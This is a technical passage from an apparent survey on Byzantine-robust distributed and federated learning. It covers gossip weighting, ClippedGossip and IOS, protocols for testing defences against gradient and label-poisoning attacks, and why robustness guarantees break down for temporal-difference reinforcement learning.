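Agents may also agree on a model that favours some of them. Suppose five honest agents are all linked to each other and use b = 1. Agent i has the loss ½(x − zᵢ)², where zᵢ is 0 for the first four agents and 5 for the fifth, so the best common model is 1. Each agent starts at its own zᵢ. The first four drop the 5 and stay at 0. The fifth drops two of the 0s it receives and averages the other two with its own 5, which gives 5/3. In later rounds, as the step size shrinks, the fifth agent's model also approaches 0.

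The cause is an asymmetry in the weights. The fifth agent gives a total weight of 2/3 to its neighbours, but they give it none. Its model receives only the 1/3 that the agent gives itself, while the other four models receive 7/6 each on average. Wu, Chen and Ling show that, with fixed weights and exact gradients, agents minimise the true average of their losses only if every model receives a total weight of 1. Otherwise they minimise some other weighted average.

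With exact gradients, asymmetric weights matter only when agents' data differ, since agents with the same loss reach its minimum under any weights. With mini-batch noise, they may matter even when the data don't differ, because Wu, Chen and Ling's error bound multiplies the asymmetry by the noise as well as by the differences in data.

Without trimming, agents can choose balanced weights. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, neighbouring agents i and j, which have dᵢ and dⱼ neighbours, give each other's models a weight equal to the smaller of 1/(dᵢ + 1) and 1/(dⱼ + 1). Each agent gives its remaining weight to its own model. The weights are the same in both directions, so every model receives a total weight of 1. Byzantine agents can lie about how many neighbours they have, so the honest agents may first need a secure way to map the network.

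### Clipping what the neighbours send

ClippedGossip, the method of He and colleagues, keeps these symmetric weights and limits how far each neighbour can pull:

xᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ + Clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τ))

This works like centred clipping at a server, with radius τ, but each agent uses its own model as the reference point. A Byzantine neighbour with weight w can move an agent by at most wτ per round.

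In the example with two groups of four, let all weights be 1/5 and τ = 0.5. Each agent in the first group moves from 0 to 0.1, and each in the second moves from 1 to 0.9. The groups get closer while the overall average stays at 0.5, because partners move by equal amounts in opposite directions. These moves depend on the messages between partners, which trimming discarded.

He and colleagues combined clipping with momentum and proved a guarantee for non-convex losses, noisy gradients and differing data. Up to constants, the floor for the average squared gradient is

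δ · G² / gap²

Here δ is the largest total weight that any honest agent gives to Byzantine neighbours, and G² is the bound on the honest gradients' spread, with B = 0. The gap, or spectral gap, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures connectivity. One round of plain averaging among honest agents multiplies their disagreement by at most 1 − gap. The guarantee requires δ to be at most of order gap². The floor does not depend on mini-batch noise.

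The share of Byzantine agents does not appear in it either. If all 20 agents in the running example are linked to each other and use equal weights, δ is 4/20, or 0.2. But if an honest agent has only seven neighbours, including all 4 Byzantine agents, equal weights give δ = 0.5.

In a poorly connected network, even one Byzantine agent can prevent honest agents from computing the true average accurately. He et al. prove this with two large groups, A and B, joined by a single link, and a Byzantine agent with one link to each. Everyone in A holds 0. In the first case, B also holds 0, while the Byzantine agent pretends to belong to a third group that holds 1, so the true average is 0. In the second case, B holds 1 and the invented group holds 0, so the true average is ½. Group A cannot distinguish the two cases because in both it is linked to one group of 0s and one group of 1s. Its answer is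 therefore wrong by at least ¼ in one of them.

Adding links helps. In a test network of two groups, one holding the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9, a second random link between the groups raised the gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286. This lowers the floor by a factor of about 3.4 if δ stays the same. Even with the extra link and no attackers, the geometric median, trimming and MOZI (a method that tests incoming models on an agent's own data) stayed at 50% accuracy, while clipping did about as well as plain averaging.

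In practice, He and colleagues set the clipping radius τ from the distances to an agent's closest neighbours, which makes it slightly smaller than the theorem requires. They report that small changes in the radius had little effect on training.

### Separating the rule's error from the weights' bias

The analysis by Wu, Chen and Ling gives a way to compare rules. It measures how far a rule's output can be from a weighted average of the honest models in the neighbourhood, as a multiple ρ of the distance from that average to the furthest honest model. This is the network counterpart of κ. A second number, χ², is the mean squared difference between 1 and the total weight each honest model receives. In the five-agent example, it is 1/9 if the first four receive equal totals. Up to a factor that depends on the network, the floor is

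(ρ²|H| + χ²) · (σ² + D²)

where |H| is the number of honest agents, σ² is the mini-batch noise, and D is the largest distance between an honest agent's true gradient and the average. Momentum or variance reduction could remove σ².

The paper's rule, iterative outlier scissor (IOS), is meant to keep both ρ and χ² small. An agent computes the weighted average of the models it has, discards the neighbour's model furthest from that average, and repeats this until it has discarded one model for each Byzantine neighbour it expects. It then averages the rest using the original symmetric weights. The proof compares the result with a balanced average of honest models, so χ² is 0. Any honest model discarded by mistake counts towards ρ.

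The theorem's conditions are very strict. It guarantees agreement only if ρ is below λ/(8√|H|), where λ is at most 1 and depends on connectivity. With 16 honest agents, this bound is at most 1/32. For IOS, the neighbours an agent discards must then have a total weight below 1/387, but in the fully connected running example their total weight is 1/5. By the same formula, a fully connected network would need more than 9,000 agents for the guarantee to cover even one Byzantine agent.

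In experiments, IOS tolerated far more. It performed well with up to 6 Byzantine agents in random networks with 20 honest agents whose data differed greatly. The table shows accuracy in a smaller network with 10 honest and 2 Byzantine agents, where each agent held images of one digit. "Clipping" is ClippedGossip, earlier called self-centred clipping, with a fixed radius.

| Rule | No attack | Reversed average | Isolation | Copied models | *A Little Is Enough* |
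|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 92% | 49% | 10% | 92% | 91% |
| Median | 78% | 75% | 33% | 81% | 82% |
| Trimmed mean | 92% | 72% | 59% | 87% | 78% |
| Clipping | 92% | 49% | 86% | 92% | 91% |
| IOS | 92% | 92% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

In the isolation attack, the Byzantine agents send messages that cancel those of the honest neighbours, so a plain weighted average leaves each agent with its own model. Trimming is vulnerable because an agent that discards 2b messages loses at least b honest ones. Wu, Chen and Ling conclude that IOS outperforms the other rules, but clipping did better against copied models and the *A Little Is Enough* attack. Clipping might also have done better against the reversed average if its radius had changed during training, as its theory prescribes.

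Balanced weights made a smaller difference than the choice of rule. In a network where agents had unequal numbers of neighbours, IOS reached 90.2% without an attack, and a similar rule with unbalanced weights reached 89.3%.

Later work has not removed the error floor. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) describes ClippedGossip as converging to a neighbourhood of the optimum. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) groups trimming, IOS and self-centred clipping into one class, in which ρ is typically above zero and the weights are not guaranteed to be balanced.

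### When every agent can reach every other

Some methods avoid the problem of sparse networks by assuming that any two agents can communicate directly. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi and colleagues, 2021) is one of these, according to He and colleagues. With secure broadcast, all honest agents receive identical copies of every update, so a Byzantine agent cannot send different models to different neighbours. These protocols do not carry over easily to networks where many pairs of agents have no direct link.

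*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) organises the participants into a tree of small committees that together compute an approximate median. For each parameter, the protocol picks a candidate value, counts the participants whose own value is no larger, then halves the search range and repeats. Each participant contributes 0 or 1 to each count, and the committees replace anything else with 0, so one Byzantine participant can change a count by at most 1.

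The protocol also adds noise to protect privacy. It tolerates Byzantine participants if they make up less than a quarter of the total, and the experiments used up to a million participants. Because the result approximates the coordinate-wise median, differences in participants' data should still leave an error floor of the median's κG², and the privacy noise should add to that error.

### How the 2020 claim has aged

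In 2020, Wu and colleagues described the existing network methods as i.i.d. or deterministic. That description is accurate for BRIDGE. It also fits MOZI, which He and colleagues say works only for i.i.d. data and has no convergence theory. It fits Peng and Ling's 2020 total-variation method less well, since He and colleagues describe it as a stochastic method for strongly convex losses with differing data, although its guarantee is weaker than that of single-machine training.

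By mid-2022, the description no longer held for supervised learning over networks, because ClippedGossip and IOS both had theorems for noisy gradients and data that differ between agents, under the strict network conditions described above. Lee and Panagou wrote in 2026 that methods of both kinds still reach only a neighbourhood of a solution. The ClippedGossip and IOS theorems also assume that each agent draws independent samples in every round from a fixed distribution. An agent that learns from a single trajectory breaks that assumption even if every other agent has the same data.

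## Testing a defence before relying on it

In experiments, the network rule IOS withstood far more Byzantine agents than its theorem allows. When a theorem covers so little, an operator can test the defence in a trial run on machines they control, with some of the machines playing the attackers. For a supervised task such as image classification, the test has four steps:

1. Fix the number of Byzantine workers and decide what they can do.
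2. Split the training data among the honest workers in several ways, from nearly identical shares to one class per worker.
3. For each split, train with the defence under every attack in a set and once without an attack. Do the same with the plain average.
4. For each split, report the defence's lowest accuracy under any attack, the plain average's lowest accuracy, and the accuracy that the defence costs when nobody attacks.

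The test should use the same batch size, momentum and model as the planned run. The defence's settings, such as a clipping radius, should stay the same across attacks, because the operator of a real run does not know which attack to tune for.

Testing each rule with 2, 4 and 5 Byzantine workers out of 20, four splits, six attacks and five random seeds takes 360 runs under attack and another 20 without. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Python library that automates these runs. One configuration file lists the splits, attacks and rules, and the library runs every combination. It also offers bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing as preliminary steps.

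González and colleagues wrote the library because most published experiments use custom code with different threat models and metrics, which makes accuracies from different papers hard to compare. An earlier suite, *Blades* (2022), was built to address similar gaps in older benchmarks, one of which supported only gradient aggregation. González and colleagues consider *Blades* useful for reproducing its own paper's experiments but hard to build on.

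### How many attackers to plan for

Papers often test defences with 20% or more of the workers Byzantine. That is plausible for 20 machines but much less so for a large federated system. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of the installations of Google's keyboard app. They consider 0.1% a practical share for attackers who only poison data, and 0.01% for attackers who send false updates.

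They call even the plain average "highly robust" at those shares. Their results support this for data poisoning, which lowered accuracy on a set of handwritten characters from 83.4% to 81.4%. But false updates from 0.01% of the devices lowered it to 73.4%, a large drop for one device in 10,000 to cause. With existing robust rules, the accuracy loss was below 1% in most settings, even when 1% of the devices were compromised.

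### Splitting the data with a Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution produces random shares that add up to 1. In a common version of the split, the operator draws one set of shares for each class and divides that class's images among the workers accordingly. A parameter β, unrelated to the β of momentum, controls how uneven the shares are. With a large β, every worker gets a similar share of each class, while with a very small β, a single worker gets nearly all the images of a class.

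For n honest workers, the chance that two images of the same class end up at the same worker is

(β + 1)/(nβ + 1)

With 16 honest workers, this is 7% at β = 5, barely more than the 6% of an even split. It rises to 12% at β = 1, 42% at β = 0.1 and 87% at β = 0.01. Because the formula depends on the number of workers, n, the same β gives a different concentration when n changes.

The theorems use G and B instead of β, so the operator should also estimate those constants for each split. A Dirichlet split by class varies only the mix of labels. If the real workers' images also differ in style or quality, the trial should reproduce those differences too.

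### Attacks, from crude to optimised

In *sign flipping*, a Byzantine worker reverses the sign of an honest gradient. González and colleagues give an example in which three honest workers send 1, 4 and 7 for one parameter and a Byzantine worker sends −4, the reverse of their average. The trimmed mean drops −4 and 7 and returns 2.5 instead of the honest average of 4, so training slows but still moves in the right direction. A robust rule should withstand an attack this crude. If it fails, then probably either the operator planned for too few attackers or the honest gradients already point in very different directions.

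In *inner-product manipulation*, every Byzantine worker sends −ε times the honest average, where the scale ε is a positive number. The attacker wants the server's update to have a negative inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the two point in broadly opposite directions, so that the loss rises. With 4 Byzantine workers out of 20, the plain average reverses direction once ε exceeds 4.

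Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) introduced the attack in *Fall of Empires* to show that a small distance between the update and the true gradient is not enough. Near the end of training the true gradient is small, so an update can be close to it and still point in the wrong direction. The same limit appears as an error floor in the later theorems.

The best ε for an attacker depends on the rule. Against the median, a large ε works well because it puts all the false values on one side of the honest ones. If the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1 although the honest average is 0.1. In the running example, 4 very low values move the median to the midpoint between the sixth and seventh lowest of the 16 honest values. With normally distributed noise, this midpoint is on average about 0.32σ below the true gradient. Momentum of 0.9 reduces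 the gap to about 0.07σ, so training can get closer to the minimum before the median changes sign.

Krum is vulnerable to a small ε. In another example from Xie and colleagues, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22, and three Byzantine workers send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because each false message is identical to the other two and close to two honest ones.

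Xie and colleagues confirmed both weaknesses on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers that drew from the same data. The median failed with 12 Byzantine workers whenever ε was positive. Krum failed with 11 when ε was 1 or less, but withstood the attack at ε = 10. These are nearly the largest numbers of attackers the two rules can tolerate, so the tests were harsher than a test with 4 attackers among 20 workers would be.

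An *optimised attack* searches for the best size instead of fixing it in advance. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, describe the search as follows:

1. The attacker averages the honest gradients it knows or, if it cannot see any, gradients computed on the corrupted workers' own clean data.
2. It chooses a harmful direction, such as the reverse of that average.
3. It looks for the largest shift in that direction that the server's rule will still accept.

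In the Krum example, this search would continue past −0.1, because Krum keeps selecting the false message until it reaches about −0.22. That value is as large as the honest average but has the opposite sign, so training would move the model in the wrong direction at its normal speed.

Keeping the server's aggregation rule secret is a weak protection. An attacker that does not know the rule keeps its message within a small distance of the honest gradients, which makes the attack only slightly less effective. In one CIFAR-10 test where attackers could not see the honest gradients, the version tailored to the rule reduced accuracy by 45.6% and the version without that knowledge by 44.5%. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced it by 30.0%. Fang and colleagues' optimised attack, from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020), reduced it by 11.8%.

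The ByzFL library applies a similar search to inner-product manipulation and *A Little Is Enough*. In each round, it tries a range of attack sizes and keeps the one that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest average. The search maximises distance in a single round, so it can miss a smaller shift that does more harm over many rounds.

In *label flipping*, a form of data poisoning, the attacker changes only the labels. For handwritten digits, the attacker usually replaces each label y with 9 − y, so an image of a 3 is labelled 6. A stronger version replaces each label with the one to which the current model assigns the lowest probability. The resulting gradients can look like those of an honest worker with unusual data.

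| Attack | Assumption it probes |
|---|---|
| Sign flipping | The operator planned for enough Byzantine workers |
| Inner-product manipulation | The true gradient is long compared with the rule's error |
| *A Little Is Enough* | Mini-batch noise is too small to hide a false message |
| Mimic | Honest workers hold similar data |
| Label flipping | Honest workers differ less from each other than from poisoned ones |
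| Optimised attack | The rule's worst case is unlikely to occur in practice |

### Passing on similar data and failing on split data

A test in which workers hold similar data can miss most of a rule's weaknesses. When Karimireddy and colleagues trained without attackers on such data, the median reached 98% accuracy, one point below the plain average. The median fell to 80% in their test where workers held different data and some digits were rare.

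In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) varied the split more finely. They trained a small network on MNIST with ten workers, one of which flipped some or all of its labels. Besides the trimmed mean, they tested FABA, which repeatedly discards the message furthest from the average, and LFighter, which clusters the gradients and discards small, dense clusters as probably poisoned.

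| β | Average, no labels flipped | Trimmed mean, no labels flipped | Average, all flipped | Trimmed mean, all flipped | FABA, all flipped | LFighter, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 91% | 83% | 81% | 94% | 94% |
| 0.03 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 75% | 74% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 80% | 85% | 73% | 77% | 82% |

At β = 5, every method passes. At β = 0.01, the trimmed mean loses 21 points under the same attack, but it loses 14 points even when no labels are wrong. So about two-thirds of the loss comes from the defence discarding useful gradients. Someone who measured accuracy only under attack would attribute the whole loss to the attacker.

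Rules also differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose when there is no attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed. The plain average and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum (another name for m-Krum) 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%.

### When the plain average beats robust rules

In the bottom row of the table, the plain average has the highest accuracy even with all of one worker's labels flipped. Peng and colleagues explain why this can happen. The average of all n messages equals the honest average plus b/n times the gap between the poisoned workers' average and the honest one. If no poisoned gradient is further than A from the honest average, the error is at most

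(b/n) · A

or 0.2A with 4 poisoned workers out of 20. A Byzantine worker can make A as large as it likes, but one that only changes labels cannot. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, the gradient for an image is the image multiplied by the model's error for each class. Each of these errors lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label says, so a wrong label cannot produce an enormous gradient.

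A robust rule's error depends on how much honest workers' gradients differ. With exact gradients and 4 attackers out of 20 workers, no (b, κ)-robust rule can guarantee a squared error below G²/3. Averaging guarantees a squared error of at most 0.04A², which is the lower bound of the two when A is less than about 2.9G. When each worker held data for a single digit, Peng and colleagues measured an A close to the largest distance between any honest gradient and the honest average, so averaging had the better guarantee. When workers hold similar data, robust rules have the better guarantee because G is close to zero but A is not.

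Peng and colleagues also proved that, when data differ this strongly, no algorithm that treats workers alike can beat the average by more than a constant factor against label poisoning. A constant factor can still matter in practice. At β = 0.03, when the poisoned worker flipped all its labels, LFighter reached 94% and the average 83%. When the worker flipped at most 80% of them, the average was the best method, and at β = 0.01 it was the best at every flip rate they tried.

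The choice between the average and a robust rule therefore depends on whether attackers can change the messages themselves. Peng and colleagues give the example of a secure email system whose users can mark spam as legitimate but cannot alter the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue similarly about banks and hospitals that train together under contract and have professionals maintain their software. They also found that limiting how much data each client contributes defends effectively against data poisoning. But the plain average offers no protection if even one worker can replace its software.

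An operator who is unsure whether to expect label flipping or invented messages should test the defence against both. A robust rule that does slightly worse than averaging under label flipping may still be the better choice if it also withstands invented messages.

### What a passed test shows

For each data split and number of attackers, González and colleagues take the highest test accuracy a rule reaches during training under each attack, then report the lowest of these values. They use the worst attack because a rule's performance varies so much between attacks. In one example with 10 honest and 2 Byzantine workers and very different data across workers, the trimmed mean, with clipping and mixing, did well against the optimised version of *A Little Is Enough* but did worse under two other attacks.

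Scoring a defence by its highest accuracy during training is more questionable. A model that reaches 90% midway through a run and ends at 10% scores 90%, but an operator would need clean test data to find the good version. Evaluations should also report the final accuracy.

The early tests of Krum and the median show how passing a test can mislead. Xie and colleagues note that Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against reversed gradients scaled to a large length, which Krum handles well. Yin and colleagues tested the median against flipped labels, which probably put false values on both sides of the honest ones. Both rules passed these tests but failed once the attacker chose a more effective size or direction for the false gradients.

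Testing a defence requires an attack designed for it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed one for their defence, DnC, which finds the direction in which the messages vary most and removes those furthest along it. On CIFAR-10, DnC reduced the largest loss of accuracy from 36.8% to 6.1%, and the 6.1% loss came from the attack designed for DnC.

Even such an attack may not be the worst possible, so the lowest accuracy in a test is only an upper limit on the defence's accuracy against the best attacker in the same setting. A result for a small image classifier also may not hold for a much larger model. A theorem gives a limit on the damage from every attack, including untried ones, but only while its assumptions hold.

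## Why the supervised guarantees fail when the learning target moves

The derivation of the error floor assumes the loss stays the same from round to round. This assumption may not hold for supervised learning on live data. Reinforcement learning departs further from it, because the learner's own estimates are part of its target.

### Regret on a changing stream

In online learning, the server commits to a model wₜ in each round before it sees that round's loss fₜ, the average of the honest workers' losses. No learner can anticipate arbitrary losses, so theorems compare it with the best single model chosen in hindsight. The total difference over T rounds is the *regret*:

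R_T = Σₜ fₜ(wₜ) − min_w Σₜ fₜ(w)

If regret grows like √T, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and the learner eventually does as well on average as the best fixed model. With linear regret, the average extra loss per round does not shrink, however long the learner trains.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, studied strongly convex losses that may change arbitrarily. Without attackers, online gradient descent has regret of order √T or log T, depending on the step size. With Byzantine workers and a robust rule, they could guarantee only linear regret. The linear term is (2/μ)C²σ²T, where μ is the curvature, C is a constant of the aggregation rule and σ is the largest distance between an honest gradient and the honest average.

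An example with three workers shows that regret can grow linearly. One honest worker always has the loss ½(w − 1)² and the other always has ½(w + 1)², so w = 0 minimizes their average loss. Training starts at w = 1, where the first worker's gradient is zero, and the Byzantine worker copies that gradient. The median gradient is then zero in every round, so the model stays at w = 1. The average honest loss there is 1 instead of ½, so the regret reaches 500 after 1,000 rounds.

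Disagreement between honest workers causes the linear regret in this example, as it did the error floor κG². A moving stream is not the cause, because the losses never change. The upper bound supports the same conclusion. If all honest workers see the same loss in each round, σ is zero and the linear term disappears, however much the loss changes between rounds.

For i.i.d. losses, Dong and colleagues measure *stochastic regret*, which uses the expected loss in place of each round's actual loss. Suppose the two honest workers now each draw a target for w of +1 or −1 at random in every round, while the Byzantine worker always pushes towards +1. The median moves towards +1 unless both honest workers draw −1, which happens in 25% of rounds. The model drifts to an average of 0.5 instead of 0, and the regret is at least 1/8 per round.

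Momentum removes this drift by reducing the disagreement between the honest workers. The regret then grows like √T or log T if the step size and the weight on new gradients shrink on a suitable schedule. However, with 16 honest workers, 4 Byzantine workers and the trimmed mean, the noise term in this guarantee is about 115 times the attack-free one, up to constant factors.

Momentum does not help in the example where each worker's loss function is the same in every round. In least-squares experiments with 30 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, momentum made regret sublinear when data were i.i.d. but sometimes increased regret when data differed between workers.

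Neither theorem guarantees sublinear regret when workers sample from the same drifting distribution. The workers' samples differ within a round, so σ is above zero, which rules out sublinear regret under the first theorem, and the momentum theorem requires a fixed distribution. Even sublinear regret would mean only that the learner matches the best fixed model, which may perform poorly if the target keeps moving.

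### How TD learning moves its own target

Temporal-difference (TD) learning has a moving target even when nothing in the environment changes. Its simplest version, TD(0), estimates the value of state s as φ(s)ᵀθ, where φ(s) is a list of numbers called features that describes the state. After the agent moves from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ and receives the reward rₜ, it updates the parameters with step size η:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η · (rₜ + γφ(sₜ₊₁)ᵀθₜ − φ(sₜ)ᵀθₜ) · φ(sₜ)

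The target is rₜ + γφ(sₜ₊₁)ᵀθₜ, the reward plus the discounted current estimate of the next state's value. In supervised learning, the target is the example's label, which does not depend on θ.

Suppose an environment has two states, A and B. From A, the agent always moves to B and receives no reward. From B, it receives a reward of 1 and then either moves to A or stays at B, with equal probability. Let γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5. Each state has its own parameter, so θ consists of the two estimates, V(A) and V(B), which both start at 0.

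| Move | Reward | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | V(B) = 0.5 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | V(A) = 0.225 |

The target for a move from A to B was 0 at the start and is now 0.45 because the estimate for B has changed. Updating A then raises the target for a move from B to A, from 1 to 1.20. The estimates keep raising each other until they reach the true values, about 6.21 for A and 6.90 for B.

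### Which steps of the supervised proof survive

Suppose 20 agents run TD learning in copies of this environment, each on its own trajectory. They send their updates to a server, which combines them with a robust rule. Each of the three steps in the error-floor derivation then needs rechecking.

**The loss falls by smoothness.** This step fails because the average TD update is generally not the gradient of any function. In a gradient, parameter j must affect the update to parameter i exactly as strongly as i affects the update to j. The average TD update has the form Āθ + b̄, with

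Ā = ΦᵀD(γP − I)Φ

where Φ holds the features, P holds the transition probabilities, D holds the share of time the agent spends in each state, and I is the identity matrix. The update can be a gradient only if Ā is symmetric.

The two-state environment does not show the problem because an agent there must move from A to B as often as from B to A, which makes Ā symmetric. The problem appears with three states that the agent visits in the order A, B, C, A, spending a third of its time in each. The estimate for B enters the target for A, so it affects the update to V(A) with strength 0.9/3 = 0.3. The estimate for A does not enter the target for B, so it has no effect on the update to V(B). Because these effects differ, no loss has this update as its gradient, and the smoothness inequality does not apply. Adding a small chance of staying in each state would not restore the symmetry.

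The supervised guarantees assume that an honest message equals the gradient on average. In reinforcement learning, even if Ā is symmetric, an honest message is biased once we know the agent's recent past. In the two-state environment, an agent spends a third of its time at A and two-thirds at B, but right after a visit to A it is always at B, so its next update contains information only about B. The gap between the probability of being at A and its long-run value halves with every step and falls below 0.001 after ten steps.

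The current estimates depend on the same recent states, so the bias does not simply cancel in expectation. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) handles this by conditioning on the parameters and state at an earlier time, far enough back that the current state barely depends on the earlier one. The current sample is then almost unbiased. The proof must also show that the parameters have changed little since that time, which is true if the step size is small compared with the inverse of the time the dependence takes to fade. Theorists developed such arguments for ordinary TD learning only recently. In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that it converges with linear features, but the first convergence rates assumed i.i.d. samples, an assumption that Bhandari and colleagues relaxed in 2018.

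The supervised guarantees assume that honest messages have limited spread. The inequality that defines κ holds for any vectors, including TD updates. But the spread of TD updates needs a new bound, because it grows with the parameters and includes differences that arise only because agents are in different states.

These differences can make the inequality useless. Suppose 20 agents explore 100 equally common states, with one parameter per state. Each message is zero except in the coordinate of the state that the agent just left. A trimmed mean with b = 4 returns 0 in a coordinate unless more than four agents leave the corresponding state at the same step, so the estimates hardly ever change, even if nobody attacks. The aggregation rule keeps the same κ in TD learning, but the convergence proof no longer applies, and the rule may be useful only with more informative messages.

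### Proving convergence by contraction

A different argument can replace the falling loss. If two sets of value estimates differ by at most x in every state, their expected targets differ by at most γx, because the estimates enter the target only after discounting. This property is called contraction. Let Eₜ be the largest error in any state's value, and suppose that the server's aggregated target for each state is off by at most e. If the server moves all its estimates a fraction η of the way to these targets, then

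Eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − η)Eₜ + η(γEₜ + e) = (1 − η(1 − γ))Eₜ + ηe

The error shrinks until the two sides balance, at

E = e/(1 − γ)

An attacker can reach this limit by making every target too high by e. The errors from successive steps, e, γe, γ²e and so on, then add up to an error of e/(1 − γ) in each state's value. At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so an error of 0.1 in every target becomes an error of 10 in the value. In supervised regression with one parameter, the same error in every label would shift the estimate by only 0.1.

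The comparison slightly overstates the problem, because values grow by the same factor as the error. With rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, so an error of 10 is a tenth of the largest value, just as an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the largest reward. But the range of the honest workers' targets also grows with 1/(1 − γ), so the aggregation error can grow too, before the recursion multiplies it again.

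With linear features, the contraction argument takes another form. The average TD update has a component towards the solution θ* of at least ω(1 − γ) times the distance to θ*, where ω is the smallest eigenvalue of ΦᵀDΦ. With one parameter per state, ω is the share of time the agent spends in the state it visits least. A constant error e in the update can move the solution by up to e/(ω(1 − γ)). In the two-state environment, ω = 1/3 and the factor 1/(ω(1 − γ)) is 30.

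*Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses contraction to analyse honest agents that learn from separate trajectories. Each agent runs TD learning or Q-learning locally, and the server averages their parameters every K steps. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and its target uses the highest estimate in the next state. The theorem assumes that noise is independent between agents and that the influence of each trajectory's starting point decays geometrically, but it allows each agent's samples to depend on each other over time.

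Up to logarithmic factors, each of 20 agents then needs a twentieth of the samples that a single agent would need for the same accuracy, and with the right K they communicate only 20 times during the whole run. According to the survey *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), the proof uses the distance to the solution in place of the loss, and tracks a generalised Moreau envelope, which is a smooth substitute for that distance.

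The twentyfold saving comes from plain averaging, which lets the agents' independent errors cancel but also lets a single Byzantine agent fully control the result. A robust rule limits that control, but the error it introduces may not cancel in the same way.

### Momentum on correlated samples

For independent noise, momentum with β = 0.9 cuts the variance of an honest message to 1/19. Samples from a trajectory may be correlated, and then it helps less. In a simple noise model where errors k rounds apart have correlation ρᵏ, the variance factor is

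(1 − β)/(1 + β) × (1 + βρ)/(1 − βρ)

The formula comes from summing the weights and correlations over all pairs of past gradients. It is a calculation for this noise model, not a published guarantee for reinforcement learning.

| Correlation ρ | Variance left at β = 0.9 | Variance left at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
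| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

At β = ρ = 0.9, momentum removes only half of the variance. In the running example with σ² = 9 and G² = 0.3, the estimated floor for the trimmed mean would be about 12.8 instead of 2.1. When successive errors are negatively correlated, as when an agent tends to alternate between states, they partly cancel and momentum works better than on independent samples.

A larger β can compensate for positive correlation, but it gives older gradients more weight in each message. To get back to 1/19 at ρ = 0.9, β must be about 0.994, which raises the average age of the gradients from 9 rounds to about 170. In TD learning, those older gradients were computed with older targets. Smaller steps help because the target moves only as fast as the estimates do, but they also slow learning.

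### Corrupted rewards and Robust-TD

Maity and Mitra studied a single learner whose rewards an adversary can falsify. At each step, with a small probability ε, the adversary replaces the true reward with one it chooses. It cannot change the states or transitions. This threat is narrower than that of a Byzantine agent, which can falsify its entire message in every round, but it isolates the difficulty of handling outliers when the data are correlated.

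Ordinary TD(0) has no protection against such rewards. If the adversary always sends the false reward C(s) in state s, TD(0) converges to

(1 − ε)θ* + ε · θ_C

where θ_C is the solution that TD learning would reach if all rewards were false. For any ε above zero, the adversary can choose C to make the result any point it likes. Suppose ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, and each state has its own parameter. Adding 10,000 to one reward in a thousand raises the average reward by 10 and every learned value by 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

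In a simulation with 100 states, ten features and ε = 0.001, the adversary injected a signal of 100,000. The estimates oscillated widely with a constant step size and converged to a wrong answer with a shrinking one, so reducing the step size cannot correct a biased target.

The defence, Robust-TD, separates the part of the update that moves with the estimates from the part that does not. A TD update has the form Aₜθₜ + bₜ, where Aₜ depends only on the features of the current and next states and bₜ = φ(sₜ)rₜ. False rewards affect only bₜ. For a fixed policy, the long-run average of bₜ is a constant, b̄, so the learner can estimate it from its entire history without using outdated targets. After a waiting period to collect data, each step works as follows:

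1. The learner observes the state, the reward and the next state.
2. For each feature, it multiplies every past reward by the value the feature had at the time, and computes a robust average of these products. The results form the estimate b̂ₜ.
3. If b̂ₜ is longer than a threshold, the learner sets it to zero for this step.
4. It moves θ by η(Aₜθₜ + b̂ₜ).

The robust average is accurate only with high probability. Without the threshold, its rare failures could produce huge updates and invalidate a guarantee on the expected squared error.

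### Why median-of-means needed a new proof

For the robust average, Maity and Mitra adapted median-of-means, which divides the data into buckets and takes the median of the bucket averages. The usual proof relies on the clean samples being independent, which makes the errors of different buckets independent too. On a trajectory, one unusual stretch of states could shift many bucket averages in the same direction.

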